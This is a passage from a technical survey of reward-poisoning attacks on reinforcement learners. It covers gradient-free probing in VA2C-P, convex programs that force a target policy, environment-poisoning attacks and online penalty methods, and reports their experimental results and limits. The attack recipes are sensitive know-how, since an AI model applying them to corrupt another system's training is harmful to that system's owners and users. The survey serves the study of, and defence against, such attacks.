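The true derivative is zero at both starting points. A step of 0.10 also gives zero, so the attacker is stuck, but a step of 0.25 crosses the threshold at 1.0 and shows that a higher report would help. With $\beta = 0.1$, the attacker then raises the report from 0.80 to 0.88, gets the same estimate of $-0.8$, and continues to 0.96 and 1.04, where the learner switches. An attacker who may change the reward by up to 0.25 succeeds this way. The second probe, at 1.13, is outside the allowed range, but this does no harm because only the attacker's copy of the learner receives it.

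The estimate of $-10$ comes from dividing the same drop of 0.2 by a much smaller step. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would move the report from 0.99 to 1.99, and the projection would then reduce it to 1.05. The estimate has the right sign, but its size mostly reflects the attacker's choice of $\Delta$.

PPO can behave similarly because of its clip. In the earlier example with two gradient steps, the learner's probability of staying after the update was 0.69 with an estimated advantage of 0.81, and 0.60 with an advantage of 0.82. The exact derivative at 0.81 is $+0.20$. A finite difference with a step of 0.01 gives $-8.8$, and one with a step of 0.2 gives $-0.33$. Re-running the update therefore reveals a jump that the derivative does not, but the estimate an attacker would use to decide how far to move the reward depends heavily on the step size. In the pseudocode, Sun and colleagues describe the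 step size $\Delta$ only as "a small value".

### Noise and random directions

PPO shuffles its batch into minibatches, so two runs on identical rewards usually produce slightly different policies. Suppose shuffling alone gives the attacker's loss a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 0.014, more than twice the 0.006 change in loss caused by raising the first reward by 0.1 in the two-step example. The attacker would have to average about 21 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error for that one reward to half the effect. A larger $\Delta$ makes the effect easier to detect, but the estimate then averages the gradient over a wider range of reward values.

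A remedy that takes less computation is to give both runs the same random seed, so that they shuffle the batch identically and differ only in the reward. The pseudocode of VA2C-P has no step that sets a seed. The real learner will shuffle the batch differently, and an attack computed for one shuffle may fit that shuffle too closely. Averaging over a few shared seeds helps but multiplies the number of runs.

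An attacker can also reduce the number of runs by changing all the rewards at once. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, analyse a family of estimators that work this way. Applied to poisoned rewards, the estimator is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{L_A\big(f(\theta, \check r + \mu u_k)\big) - L_A\big(f(\theta, \check r)\big)}{\mu}\, u_k,$$

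where each $u_k$ is a random direction, for example a list of independent draws from a normal distribution, and $\mu$ sets the size of the perturbation. Both evaluations use the same random draw. The number of runs is now $K$, which the attacker can choose, instead of the number of rewards.

On average, this estimator gives the gradient of a smoothed loss, the mean of $L_A$ over random perturbations of the current rewards. The smoothed loss has a nonzero slope even for the two-action learner. At a reported reward of 0.80 with $\mu = 0.1$, its derivative is about $-0.11$, whereas a fixed step of 0.1 gave exactly 0. But only about one draw in 44 is large enough to cross the threshold, and the rest contribute zero.

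Using fewer runs also makes the gradient estimate noisier. When the loss is close to linear and the directions are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error is $(N+1)/K$ times the squared length of the true gradient, where $N$ is the number of rewards and $K$ is the number of random directions. With 80 rewards and 80 random directions, the error is about as large as the gradient, while perturbing each reward separately would give an almost exact estimate. With eight directions, the estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the true gradient. Using fewer runs per step saves the attacker computation only if many rough steps make more progress than a few accurate ones.

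Qiu and colleagues proved that the version with normally distributed directions is identical to a policy gradient estimate in a one-step reinforcement learning problem. The perturbation is the action, and the loss at the unperturbed point is the *baseline*, a reference value subtracted to reduce noise. An attacker who uses this estimator is therefore training a small reinforcement learner to poison another one. Qiu and colleagues reduced the noise further by replacing the single baseline with an average of recent evaluations and by reusing old evaluations in each new estimate. They tested the method on synthetic functions, a black-box attack on a finished model and the fine-tuning of language models, but not on poisoning. A poisoner could reuse evaluations only within a batch, because the next batch changes the function it is minimising.

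### The loss that the attacker measures

Every probe needs a value for the attacker's loss. When the aim is ruin, VA2C-P estimates it by importance sampling with a ratio for each step, and subtracts a value estimate:

$$L_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \frac{\pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)} \big(G_t - V_\omega(s_t)\big).$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted sum of true rewards from step $t$ on, and $V_\omega$ is a value network that the attacker trains on the learner's experience. Sun and colleagues call this network the *adversarial critic*. When $G_t$ is above $V_\omega(s_t)$, the action went better than usual in that state, so the attacker lowers its loss by making that action less likely.

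Many learners already have a value network, but under attack it is trained on poisoned rewards and gives wrong values. The attacker sees the rewards before changing them, so it can train a value network on the real ones. Subtracting the state's value also makes the estimate less noisy. In each state the ratios average to 1 over the learner's own choices, so the subtraction changes the expected loss only by a constant. Without the subtraction, every recorded action in an environment with only positive rewards would look worth discouraging, and the attacker would need far more data to tell good actions from bad ones.

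### Which updates to poison

The attacker may poison only $C$ of the $K$ updates in a training run. (This $K$ is unrelated to the number of random directions.) Sun and colleagues choose the updates with a measure that they call the *stability radius*. For a single update, it is the smallest attack power that can change the resulting policy by more than a given amount $\delta$:

$$\phi_\delta = \inf\big\{\epsilon : \text{some } \check D \text{ with } U(D, \check D) \le \epsilon \text{ gives } d^{\max}(\pi', \check\pi') > \delta \big\}.$$

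Clean training produces the policy $\pi'$, and poisoned training produces $\check\pi'$. The quantity $d^{\max}$ is the largest distance between their action probabilities in any state. An update with a small radius is vulnerable to poisoning. The definition contains no derivative, so it also applies to learners whose updates are discontinuous.

For example, the two-state learner with one parameter stays with probability 0.562 after a clean update on one copy of each of its four transitions. To move that probability by 0.05, an attacker has to shrink the gap between the rewards for staying and moving from 1 to about 0.19. The smallest change that does this alters all four rewards by about 0.40 each, so the stability radius for $\delta = 0.05$ is about 0.40.

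Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage within the radius. If the policy changes by at most $\delta$ in any state, its return falls by no more than

$$\frac{4\delta^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{s,a}|A(s,a)| + 2\delta \sum_s g(s) \max_a |A(s,a)|,$$

where $A$ is the advantage under the clean policy and $g(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to state $s$. With their discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about six times the largest advantage. With $\delta = 0.1$ it is more than 400 times, which is too loose to reassure anyone. Their main text mentions only the term in $\delta^2$, although the other term can be the larger one for very small changes. The result also runs in one direction only. A small change in the policy rules out a large loss, but a large change does not guarantee one.

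Computing the exact radius would require searching over every possible attack, so VA2C-P instead runs the inner loop at full power and measures the distance between the poisoned and clean policies, averaged over the states in the batch. It keeps a list of these distances and poisons the current batch if its distance ranks high enough. If VA2C-P has already poisoned $c$ updates when it reaches update $k$, the threshold is the $1 - (C-c)/(K-k)$ quantile of the list.

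Suppose the attacker may poison 300 of 1,000 updates and has poisoned 120 of the first 400. It has 180 left for the remaining 600, so it poisons the next batch if that batch's distance ranks in the top 30% of those seen so far. If it had poisoned only 60, the share would rise to 40%. The rule has to use past distances to predict future ones. It has few to compare at the beginning, and it always poisons the first batch because that batch's distance is the only one on the list.

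### Planning one update ahead

VA2C-P is greedy, since it plans for one update at a time. Sun and colleagues derive a condition that a greedy attack must satisfy to be optimal over the whole run. With two updates, the reward changes that most reduce the return after the first update must point in the same direction as those that most reduce it after the second. For vanilla policy gradient, an attacker can check this once the second batch arrives, after the first has already been poisoned.

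The derivation assumes a differentiable update, which PPO supposedly lacks. It also assumes that the environment and the policies are deterministic, but all four learners in the main experiments have random policies. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the greedy attack may not be the best one even where the condition holds. The analysis clarifies what an attacker loses by being greedy, but it gives no guarantee for the attacks that Sun and colleagues ran.

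The measured policy distance can be zero even for a batch that the attack needs to poison. In the earlier example, where the learner moves its value estimates halfway towards each new reward, the first of the two poisoned reports was necessary but left the policy unchanged. The rule for spending the budget would therefore rank that batch at the bottom. Policy gradient learners are less prone to this problem because each update usually shifts their action probabilities a little.

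### A hidden learner

If the attacker cannot see the learner's parameters, it runs all the probes on a substitute, the imitating policy from the previous section. Sun and colleagues rely on *transfer*, the common finding that an attack on one model often works on a similar one. But the substitute starts from different random parameters and learns from experience that another policy gathered. PPO's probability ratios are then partly wrong, because the policy in the denominator did not choose the recorded actions.

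The attacker must still know which algorithm the learner uses, because it has to run that algorithm itself. An appendix to the same work describes a weaker attacker that sees only the stream of experience, but the black-box version of VA2C-P needs more information than that. Re-running an update removes the need for a derivative, but it makes the attacker more dependent on knowing the update rule, including settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch.

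### How well the attack worked

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on vanilla policy gradient, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. A2C adds a learned value function to the policy gradient, and ACKTR takes similar steps but rescales them to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. The five environments were CartPole, LunarLander and three simulated walking robots (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah). They averaged all results over ten random seeds. The policy networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, which is partly why so many reruns were feasible.

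They compared VA2C-P with three alternatives: no poisoning, random reward changes at random updates, and AC-P, a simplified version that computes its attack the same way but chooses at random which updates to poison. Both AC-P and VA2C-P reduced the reward more than random changes did. VA2C-P beat AC-P in almost all cases, which supports the rule for choosing updates. The results appear as charts without a table of values, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes.

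An attacker able to alter states, actions and rewards did even better by picking the most vulnerable of the three at each update. Anyone repeating the attacks on discrete actions will have to resolve a discrepancy in how attack power is defined. The printed formula divides the number of flips by the square root of the batch size, so with 100 actions, a power of 0.1 allows one flip. According to the accompanying text, the same power allows a tenth of the actions, or ten flips.

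The targeted attacks aimed to make the learner always choose "right" in CartPole and LunarLander. VA2C-P succeeded by changing states, actions or rewards. The comparison method, which shifted each observed state to make the target action more likely, mostly failed even with much more attack power. It had worked on Q-learners, but a policy gradient learner pushed to a probability of 0.51 for the target action still chooses another action 49% of the time.

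Sun and colleagues also attacked SAC, an off-policy learner that trains on small samples from all its past experience. VA2C-P reduced SAC's reward significantly when it had a power of 0.6 and could poison every update. This test gave the attacker a lot of access, since it could alter each sample just as the learner drew it.

Tests by other researchers have been less favourable. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the original code against PPO in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, with the learner's parameters hidden. They compared it with their own attack, which alters rewards by a fixed rule and never models the update.

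| Attack on PPO in Swimmer | Average reward per episode during training | Time to compute the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.07 | – |
| VA2C-P | 25.49 | 7,049.5 s |
| Rule-based attack, Xu and colleagues | 14.75 | 135.7 s |

VA2C-P lowered the reward by 15%, while the rule-based attack lowered it by 51% and took about a fiftieth of the time. The run had 600 episodes of 1,000 steps, and VA2C-P spent almost 12 seconds on each episode. If it probed every reward once, as in the pseudocode, each imitated update took less than 12 milliseconds. A large network could not be updated that quickly.

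This test covered one learner in one environment, and the designers of a rival attack ran it. The PPO learner was also weak. Xu and colleagues put the best achievable reward in Swimmer at about 120, and they noted that their own PPO implementation learned better than the one in the VA2C-P code. They did use the original work's limits on the attacker and averaged ten runs.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a closer result in a second comparison on the same task. A different black-box attack did about as much damage as VA2C-P and again ran about 50 times faster, the most consistent result of the two tests. VA2C-P had access to the learner's parameters this time, which may explain why it did better. The paper calls the comparison unfair because VA2C-P had more information and the new attack was run under limits it was not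 designed for.

Xu and colleagues note that the attacker needs the whole batch before it can choose any change, so it cannot attack a learner that updates on each reward as it arrives. They also say that VA2C-P works only on on-policy learners, but the SAC test contradicts this, at least for an attacker with that much access.

### Poisoning one learner among many

In *federated* reinforcement learning, several agents train separately on private data and send their parameters to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back as the starting point for the next round. Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who alters one agent's rewards to spoil the shared policy.

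When a federated version of VA2C-P attacked PPO, the shared policy still performed about as well as it did with clean training. Ma, Etesami and Rathi attribute this weakness to the attacker's critic, which restarts every round and has only a few local steps to learn. They therefore gave the poisoned agent two critics. A private critic trains on the true rewards, stays with the attacker and keeps what it has learned between rounds. A public critic trains on the poisoned rewards and goes to the server, where it corrupts the shared value function too.

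They also dropped the reruns. Their attacker computes the agent's own objective $J$ from the true rewards, takes its gradient with respect to those rewards and moves them as far as the budget allows:

$$\check r = r - \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_r J}{\lVert \nabla_r J \rVert}.$$

This requires computing one gradient instead of running one update per reward, but it measures how the rewards affect the objective under the current policy and leaves out how the policy will change. In the simplest case they discuss, $J$ is the discounted sum of rewards and its gradient is the list of discount factors. The attacker then lowers every reward, the early ones most, regardless of which actions the agent took. PPO's objective has a similar problem if the attacker evaluates it before the policy changes, because every probability ratio is then 1 and the gradient does not depend on whether an action was good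 or bad.

The attack nevertheless did damage in experiments with five seeds, 200 rounds and five local steps per round. With a budget of $\epsilon = 1$, one poisoned agent could spoil a system of three or four agents, depending on the environment. The attack failed against five agents in CartPole with vanilla policy gradient. The budget here limits the length of the whole vector of reward changes, while Sun and colleagues divide that length by the square root of the number of rewards. In an episode of 300 steps, a budget of 1 therefore allows a root-mean-square change of only 0.06 per reward.

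With a budget of 100, a single poisoned agent could affect a system of 100 agents. In CartPole, poisoning a constant share of the agents also remained effective as the system grew from 4 agents to 100. Ma, Etesami and Rathi prove that, under certain conditions, a small enough attack lowers the shared objective. They also prove that the largest budget their guarantee covers grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the number of agents. The proof assumes a differentiable objective and one local step per round, while the experiments used five local steps.

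They tried one defence, in which the server ran each submitted policy for ten episodes and gave more weight to the policies that earned more reward. In systems of two agents, one of them poisoned, the defence limited the harm in CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed in HalfCheetah, which they consider closer to real applications.

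## Replacing the argmax with optimality conditions

An attacker with a target policy already knows what the learner's argmax should return, so it can write inequalities that the rewards must satisfy for that policy to score highest, without differentiating the argmax. Ma and colleagues used this idea to turn poisoning a planning learner into a problem that standard software solves exactly, with no need to probe rewards one by one or choose a step size.

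### From the bilevel problem to a convex program

The planning learner works from its estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$ and average recorded rewards $\hat R$. The attacker may set the recorded rewards to any values but leaves the states and actions alone, so $\hat P$ never changes. It looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{\check r}\ \lVert \check r - r \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \{\pi^\dagger\} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\Big],$$

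where $\hat R$ now averages the poisoned rewards $\check r$. The exponent $p$ sets how the attacker measures the change: $p = 2$ gives the Euclidean distance and $p = 1$ the sum of the absolute changes. The braces mean that the target policy must be the only maximiser, so that the learner cannot break a tie in favour of another policy.

A policy is the only optimal one exactly when its action has the highest Q value in every state, so the attacker can replace the argmax with the condition $Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) > Q(s,a)$ for every other action $a$. The strict inequality causes a difficulty, because there may be no cheapest solution. In the two-state example, where staying pays 1 and moving pays 0, setting all four recorded rewards to 0.5 makes the actions tie, at a Euclidean cost of 1. Any further push makes moving strictly better, so the attacker can get as close to a cost of 1 as it likes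 but cannot reach it. Ma and colleagues therefore require a margin $m > 0$:

$$Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ \ge\ Q(s,a) + m \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s).$$

In the example this raises the cost to $1 + m$, but the learner still chooses the target action if each of its Q values is off by less than $m/2$.

The Q values in this condition have to be the ones the learner will compute from the poisoned rewards, which means that they must satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. That equation contains a maximum over actions, and a maximum is not linear. But the margin already guarantees that the target action is the best one, so the attacker can put it in place of the maximum:

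$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s'))\big].$$

The expectation over next states uses the fixed estimates $\hat P$, so every constraint is now linear in the unknowns (the poisoned rewards, their averages and the Q values). The objective is convex for $p \ge 1$, so every local minimum is global. The margin makes the constraints slightly stricter than in the original bilevel problem, so the optimal objective value can be slightly higher.

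### Feasibility and cost

Ma and colleagues prove that a solution exists for any target policy. Their argument runs the Bellman equation backwards. Every table of Q values belongs to exactly one reward function,

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

so the attacker can write down a table in which the target policy wins and read off the rewards. The simplest table gives every target action a value of $m$ and every other action 0. The rewards are then $(1-\gamma)m$ for target actions and $-\gamma m$ for the rest. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $m = 1$ and "always move" as the target, this means 0.1 for moving and $-0.9$ for staying, at a Euclidean cost of 2.69.

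The proof assumes that the dataset contains every action at least once in every state, and that rewards may take any value. Real rewards often have limits. If the recorded rewards in the example had to stay between 0 and 1, no attack could achieve a margin above 1.

The minimum-cost attack for $m = 1$ follows from symmetry. States A and B are mirror images, and averaging any successful attack with its mirror image gives another successful attack with no higher cost. The attacker can therefore treat the two states alike. Both states then have the same value, so an action's next state doesn't affect future reward, and the gap between two Q values equals the gap between the two rewards. Splitting the required change evenly between the two rewards minimizes the cost and gives the swap described earlier, with a cost of 2. The solver that Ma and colleagues ran returned the same poisoned dataset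 and cost.

They also bound the cost in advance. Let $\eta$ be the largest amount by which any target action falls short of the required margin on clean data:

$$\eta = \max_s \Big[\max_{a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)} Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) + m\Big]_+ .$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. With $N$ records in total and at least $n$ for every pair of state and action, the cheapest attack satisfies

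$$\tfrac12 (1-\gamma)\,\eta\, n^{1/p} \ \le\ \lVert \check r - r \rVert_p \ \le\ \tfrac12 (1+\gamma)\,\eta\, N^{1/p}.$$

In the example, the clean Q values are 10 for staying and 9 for moving, so $\eta = 10 - 9 + 1 = 2$. With $n = 1$, $N = 4$ and $p = 2$, the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8, and the true cost of 2 lies between them.

The upper bound comes from an attack that raises the Q values of target actions by $\eta/2$ and lowers all others by the same amount. Here it gives 10 for moving and 9 for staying, which is the optimal swap. The bound is nearly twice the size of that attack's reward change because it allows for the worst case, where a reward must change by $1+\gamma$ times as much as its Q value. The lower bound holds because at least one Q value must change by $\eta/2$, and a change in rewards can move a Q value by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much if the learner keeps collecting the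 altered reward forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two bounds in this example would differ by a factor of about 400, so an attacker learns little from them about exactly how large a reward change is needed.

If the dataset contained a hundred copies of each of the four records, the Euclidean norm of the attacker's changes would rise from 2 to 20, but each record would still change by 1. More clean data of the same kind therefore does not protect the learner from an attacker who can alter all of it.

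A large change to the rewards can leave the policy unchanged. *Reward shaping*, for example, speeds up learning by adding bonuses based on the values of states, without changing the optimal policy. When Ma and colleagues applied it to the two-state data, the rewards became 0 for staying and $-1$ for moving. This also changes every reward by 1, for the same Euclidean distance of 2, but the learner still stays.

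In two larger tests, the learner navigated a grid. In the first, it lost 1 point in most cells and 10 in grey cells, and the attacker wanted it to take a shorter route across grey cells. The attack succeeded by changing the rewards by 2.64 in Euclidean norm, compared with a norm of 21.61 for the original rewards. In the second, the attacker sent the learner to the more distant of two goals with a change of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. Both attacks used a margin of 0.1, which helps keep the changes small.

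Minimising the sum of absolute changes instead concentrated the changes in fewer rewards. In the first grid, the attacker only raised the reward for "go up" at the goal, by 3.27. In the learner's estimated environment, the learner stays at the goal forever and can collect this reward at every step, so it goes there quickly despite two penalties of 10 on the way. This attack depends on the dataset containing actions taken after arrival at the goal. If episodes ended there, the attacker would have to spread its changes along the route. In the second grid, the attacker altered 12 of 124 rewards.

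### Linear-quadratic control

The same approach works for one important class of problems with continuous states and actions. In *linear-quadratic control*, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, $s' = As + Ba + \text{noise}$, and the learner minimises a quadratic loss,

$$\tfrac12 s^\top W s + v^\top s + a^\top U a + c.$$

The reward is minus this loss. The best policy is linear, $a = Fs + f$, and it has a known formula:

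$$F = -\gamma\,(U + \gamma B^\top X B)^{-1} B^\top X A,$$

where the matrix $X$ solves the *Riccati equation*, the counterpart of the Bellman equation for this setting. The learner of Ma and colleagues estimates $A$ and $B$ from recorded transitions, fits the loss to the recorded rewards, and applies the formula.

The formula looks far from linear, but the attacker has already fixed the target $F^\dagger$. Multiplying through by the inverted matrix gives

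$$-\gamma B^\top X A = (U + \gamma B^\top X B)\,F^\dagger,$$

which is linear in the unknowns $X$ and $U$. Substituting $F^\dagger$ into the Riccati equation makes that linear too. Not every linear policy is a possible outcome, so the attacker first writes down a loss of its own and takes the policy that is optimal for it as the target.

When the learner fits the loss, it requires $W$ to be positive semidefinite and $U$ to be positive definite by a fixed amount, so that the loss curves upwards and has a sensible minimum. The fit is therefore a constrained optimisation inside the attacker's, and it has no simple linear optimality condition. Ma and colleagues move the constraints out of the inner problem by requiring an unconstrained least-squares fit to the poisoned rewards to satisfy them. An unconstrained fit is optimal when the derivatives of the squared error are zero. These conditions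 are linear, so the whole problem becomes convex.

This surrogate is stricter because it excludes attacks that rely on the learner's constraints to correct the fit. In an example from the paper's appendix, a learner that minimises $(a+3)^2$ over $a \ge 0$ returns $a = 0$. The unconstrained minimum is at $a = -3$, which violates the constraint, so the surrogate has no solution although the original problem does. An attacker using the surrogate may change the data more than necessary, but any attack found this way is valid, and one always exists for a target chosen as described above.

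The attack was tested on a simulated vehicle whose learner trained on 400 recorded steps. With clean data, the vehicle drove to the point (0, 0), and the attacker wanted it to drive to (0, 1). Changing the reward vector, which had a length of 112.94, by a total of 0.73 made the learned policy match the target to every printed digit. A sparse version of the attack altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. The target was modest, however, because the attack only had to shift the offset $f$ and left the matrix $F$ almost unchanged. The vehicle steered in much the same way but aimed at a different point.

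### Altering where actions lead

An attacker who controls a simulator or a market may be able to change the dynamics as well as the rewards. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies this case for learners that maximise their average reward per step. The attacker knows the environment completely but not the learner's algorithm.

They place the margin on the average reward of whole policies, so the target must beat every other deterministic policy by $m$. With 100 states and two actions there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ rivals. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to beat the *neighbours* of the target, the policies that differ from it in a single state, and there are only 100 of these. The margin over a neighbour is closely related to the condition on Q values:

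$$\rho(\pi^\dagger) - \rho(\pi') = \mu_{\pi'}(s)\,\big[Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the average reward, $\pi'$ is the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\mu_{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of time $\pi'$ spends in $s$, and $Q$ is the target policy's Q-function.

If the attacker changes only rewards, these shares stay fixed and the problem is again convex and always feasible. Changing the dynamics also changes the shares, so the constraints multiply unknown probabilities by unknown shares. The problem is then no longer convex and may have no solution. In the two-state example, staying earns a reward of 1 wherever it leads, so no change to the transitions can make moving the better choice. In a four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues simulated, attacks on the dynamics were impossible for margins above 0.85.

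Convexity returns if the attacker leaves the target policy's own actions untouched and alters only the alternatives. The values and visiting times of the target policy then stay as they were, and the attacker can calculate them beforehand. One such attack diverts the alternatives towards the state with the lowest value. An extended version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), combines changes to rewards and transitions, adds discounted returns, and shows that this restricted problem splits into a separate small problem for each alternative action. The times to compute an attack on a chain of states show how much this helps:

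| What the attacker changes | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Rewards and transitions, alternatives only | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Rewards and transitions, all actions | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |

Rakhsha and colleagues solved the two slower problems only approximately, so the guarantee of a global optimum does not cover them.

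An attacker that leaves the rewards for the target actions unchanged must make larger changes at first but smaller ones later. In the two-state example, it would have to lower the reward for staying from 1 to $-1$ in both states, a change with Euclidean norm 2.83, compared with 2 for the swap. If the learner trains online and the attacker alters rewards as they arrive, the swap changes a reward by 1 at every step for as long as training lasts. The restricted attack changes the reward by 2 when the learner stays and leaves it unchanged when the learner moves, so the attacker no longer has to alter any rewards once the learner always moves.

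This gives a way to attack online learners without modelling their updates. The attacker computes the poisoned environment once and feeds the learner rewards and next states from it. A learner's *regret* is the reward it has lost by not always following the best policy. Every departure from the target now adds to regret, so if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the share of steps with departures must shrink. In simulations with UCRL, an algorithm that guarantees such slow growth, both the departures and the attacker's average cost kept falling. With Q-learning they levelled off, because it kept taking occasional random actions.

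### Unknown dynamics

All of these attackers know the transition probabilities or can estimate them from a complete dataset. Li and colleagues instead assume an attacker that knows only which next states can follow each action.

It can change the transitions only by replacing a recorded next state. With probability $\kappa_{s,a}$ it swaps the true next state for one drawn at random from the possible ones, so the learner experiences

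$$\check P(s' \mid s,a) = (1 - \kappa_{s,a})\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \kappa_{s,a}\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal S'_{s,a}|}$$

for every $s'$ in the set $\mathcal S'_{s,a}$ of possible next states. This gives the attacker one dial for each pair of state and action. It can blur the outcome of an action but cannot direct it to a chosen state.

The attacker starts from the constrained problem of Ma and colleagues, but it has to solve it a few samples at a time. Li and colleagues therefore replace the margin constraint with a penalty on violations, and minimise

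$$\tfrac12 \sum_{s,a} (\check r_{s,a} - r_{s,a})^2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\sum_{s,a}\kappa_{s,a}^2 + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\sum_{s,\,a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)} \big[\check Q_{s,a} + m - \check Q_{s,\pi^\dagger(s)}\big]_+^2 .$$

The weight $\rho$ sets how heavily the attack penalizes altered transitions, and $\nu$ sets the penalty for missing the margin. With a finite $\nu$ the attack always falls short of the target margin. If the attacker changes only rewards in the two-state example and aims for a margin of 1, it achieves 0.33 with $\nu = 1$, 0.90 with $\nu = 10$ and 0.99 with $\nu = 100$. Below $\nu = 0.5$ it does not change the policy. The attacker therefore raises $\nu$ as training proceeds.

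### The double-sampling problem

The Bellman equations remain as constraints, and the obvious next step would be to penalise violations of them as well. For a pair $(s,a)$ the penalty would be

$$\big(\check Q_{s,a} - \check r_{s,a} - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\check Q_{s',\pi^\dagger(s')}]\big)^2 .$$

The gradient of this error is a product of two factors, each containing an average over next states. An unbiased estimate needs an independent next state for each factor, but the attacker sees only one, because the environment continues from that state. Zhu and Ying (2019), in *Borrowing From the Future*, describe this *double-sampling problem* as one of the main challenges for ordinary learners that try to minimise the same error.

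Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its correct Q value is 4.5, at which the true penalty is zero. An attacker that computes the penalty from single next states gets $(4.5 - 0)^2$ or $(4.5 - 9)^2$ with equal probability, which averages 20.25. This excess equals $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the excess does not shrink with more data and that it depends on the Q values themselves. An optimiser that minimises it will pull the values of the two next states together, although nothing in the environment justifies this.

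A simulator that could return two next states for the same action would solve the problem, but *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) notes that nobody can build one from logged data. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) reviews another remedy, which trains a second estimator to supply one of the two averages and turns the task into a saddle-point problem. Li and colleagues rejected this type of method because it would add many extra variables when the numbers of states and actions are large.

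### An inner problem with an explicit solution

They instead let the attacker choose the Q values and treat the poisoned rewards as the answer to an inner problem:

$$\check r(\kappa, \check Q) = \arg\min_{\check r}\ \tfrac12\sum_{s,a} \Big(\check r_{s,a} - \check Q_{s,a} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \check P(s' \mid s,a)\, \check Q_{s',\pi^\dagger(s')}\Big)^2 .$$

The squared error is the same, but the only variable is now the reward, which appears outside the average. The gradient with respect to $\check r_{s,a}$ is the expression inside the brackets, which contains one average and so needs only one sample. The minimum is $\check Q_{s,a}$ minus the discounted value of the next state, the same rearranged Bellman equation that Ma and colleagues used to prove feasibility. Because this formula is explicit, the attacker can differentiate it directly and does not need the implicit function theorem, which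 general bilevel methods use when the inner solution has no formula.

After each batch, the attacker uses the recorded transitions to take one small step on each set of variables:

1. It moves the poisoned reward $\check r_{s,a}$ towards $\check Q_{s,a} - \gamma \check Q_{\check s',\pi^\dagger(\check s')}$, where $\check s'$ is the next state that the learner received.
2. It adjusts the Q values to bring the poisoned rewards closer to the true ones and to reduce violations of the margin.
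3. It adjusts each $\kappa_{s,a}$ and clips it to the range from 0 to 1.

The attacker then poisons the next batch with the new settings. In the second step, the exact gradient would again multiply two averages over next states. The attacker replaces one of these averages with its running estimate of $\check r_{s,a}$, which averages many earlier samples. This avoids most of the bias that would come from estimating both averages with the same sample. The running estimate still depends slightly on the current sample, because the first step has just used that sample to update it, but this dependence shrinks with the step size.

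This version loses much of the original's appeal. The attacker has to choose step sizes for three sets of variables and a schedule for $\nu$. The Bellman equation now multiplies $\kappa$ by the unknown Q values, so the problem is not convex and the method may converge to a poor local solution. Li and colleagues left a convergence analysis for future work.

They tested the attack on a Q-learning agent in a small maze. The agent lost 1 point for each move and 5 for grey cells, gained 10 for reaching the goal, and failed to move 70% of the time. A clean learner turned right at an early junction, but the attacker wanted it to go down, through the grey cells. Over five runs, the poisoned learner came to prefer going down by an average of 1.0 in Q value, the margin the attacker had set, and its Q values converged to those the attacker had planned. Raising $\rho$ shifted the attack from altering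 transitions to altering rewards.

The maze was a favourable setting because the environment produced one transition for every state-action pair in each round. An online learner normally visits some states rarely, so the attacker's estimates for those states would improve slowly. The method does not require a particular learning algorithm, but the test used only Q-learning.

### Where the constraints stop working

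The guarantee that every target policy is reachable depends on the attacker being able to set each action's reward separately. In large environments, learners usually estimate rewards from *features* of states and actions, so changing one reward changes others. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study environments in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. They leave the rewards of target actions unchanged, limit the size of the reward weights, and solve a convex program for the largest margin the target policy can achieve.

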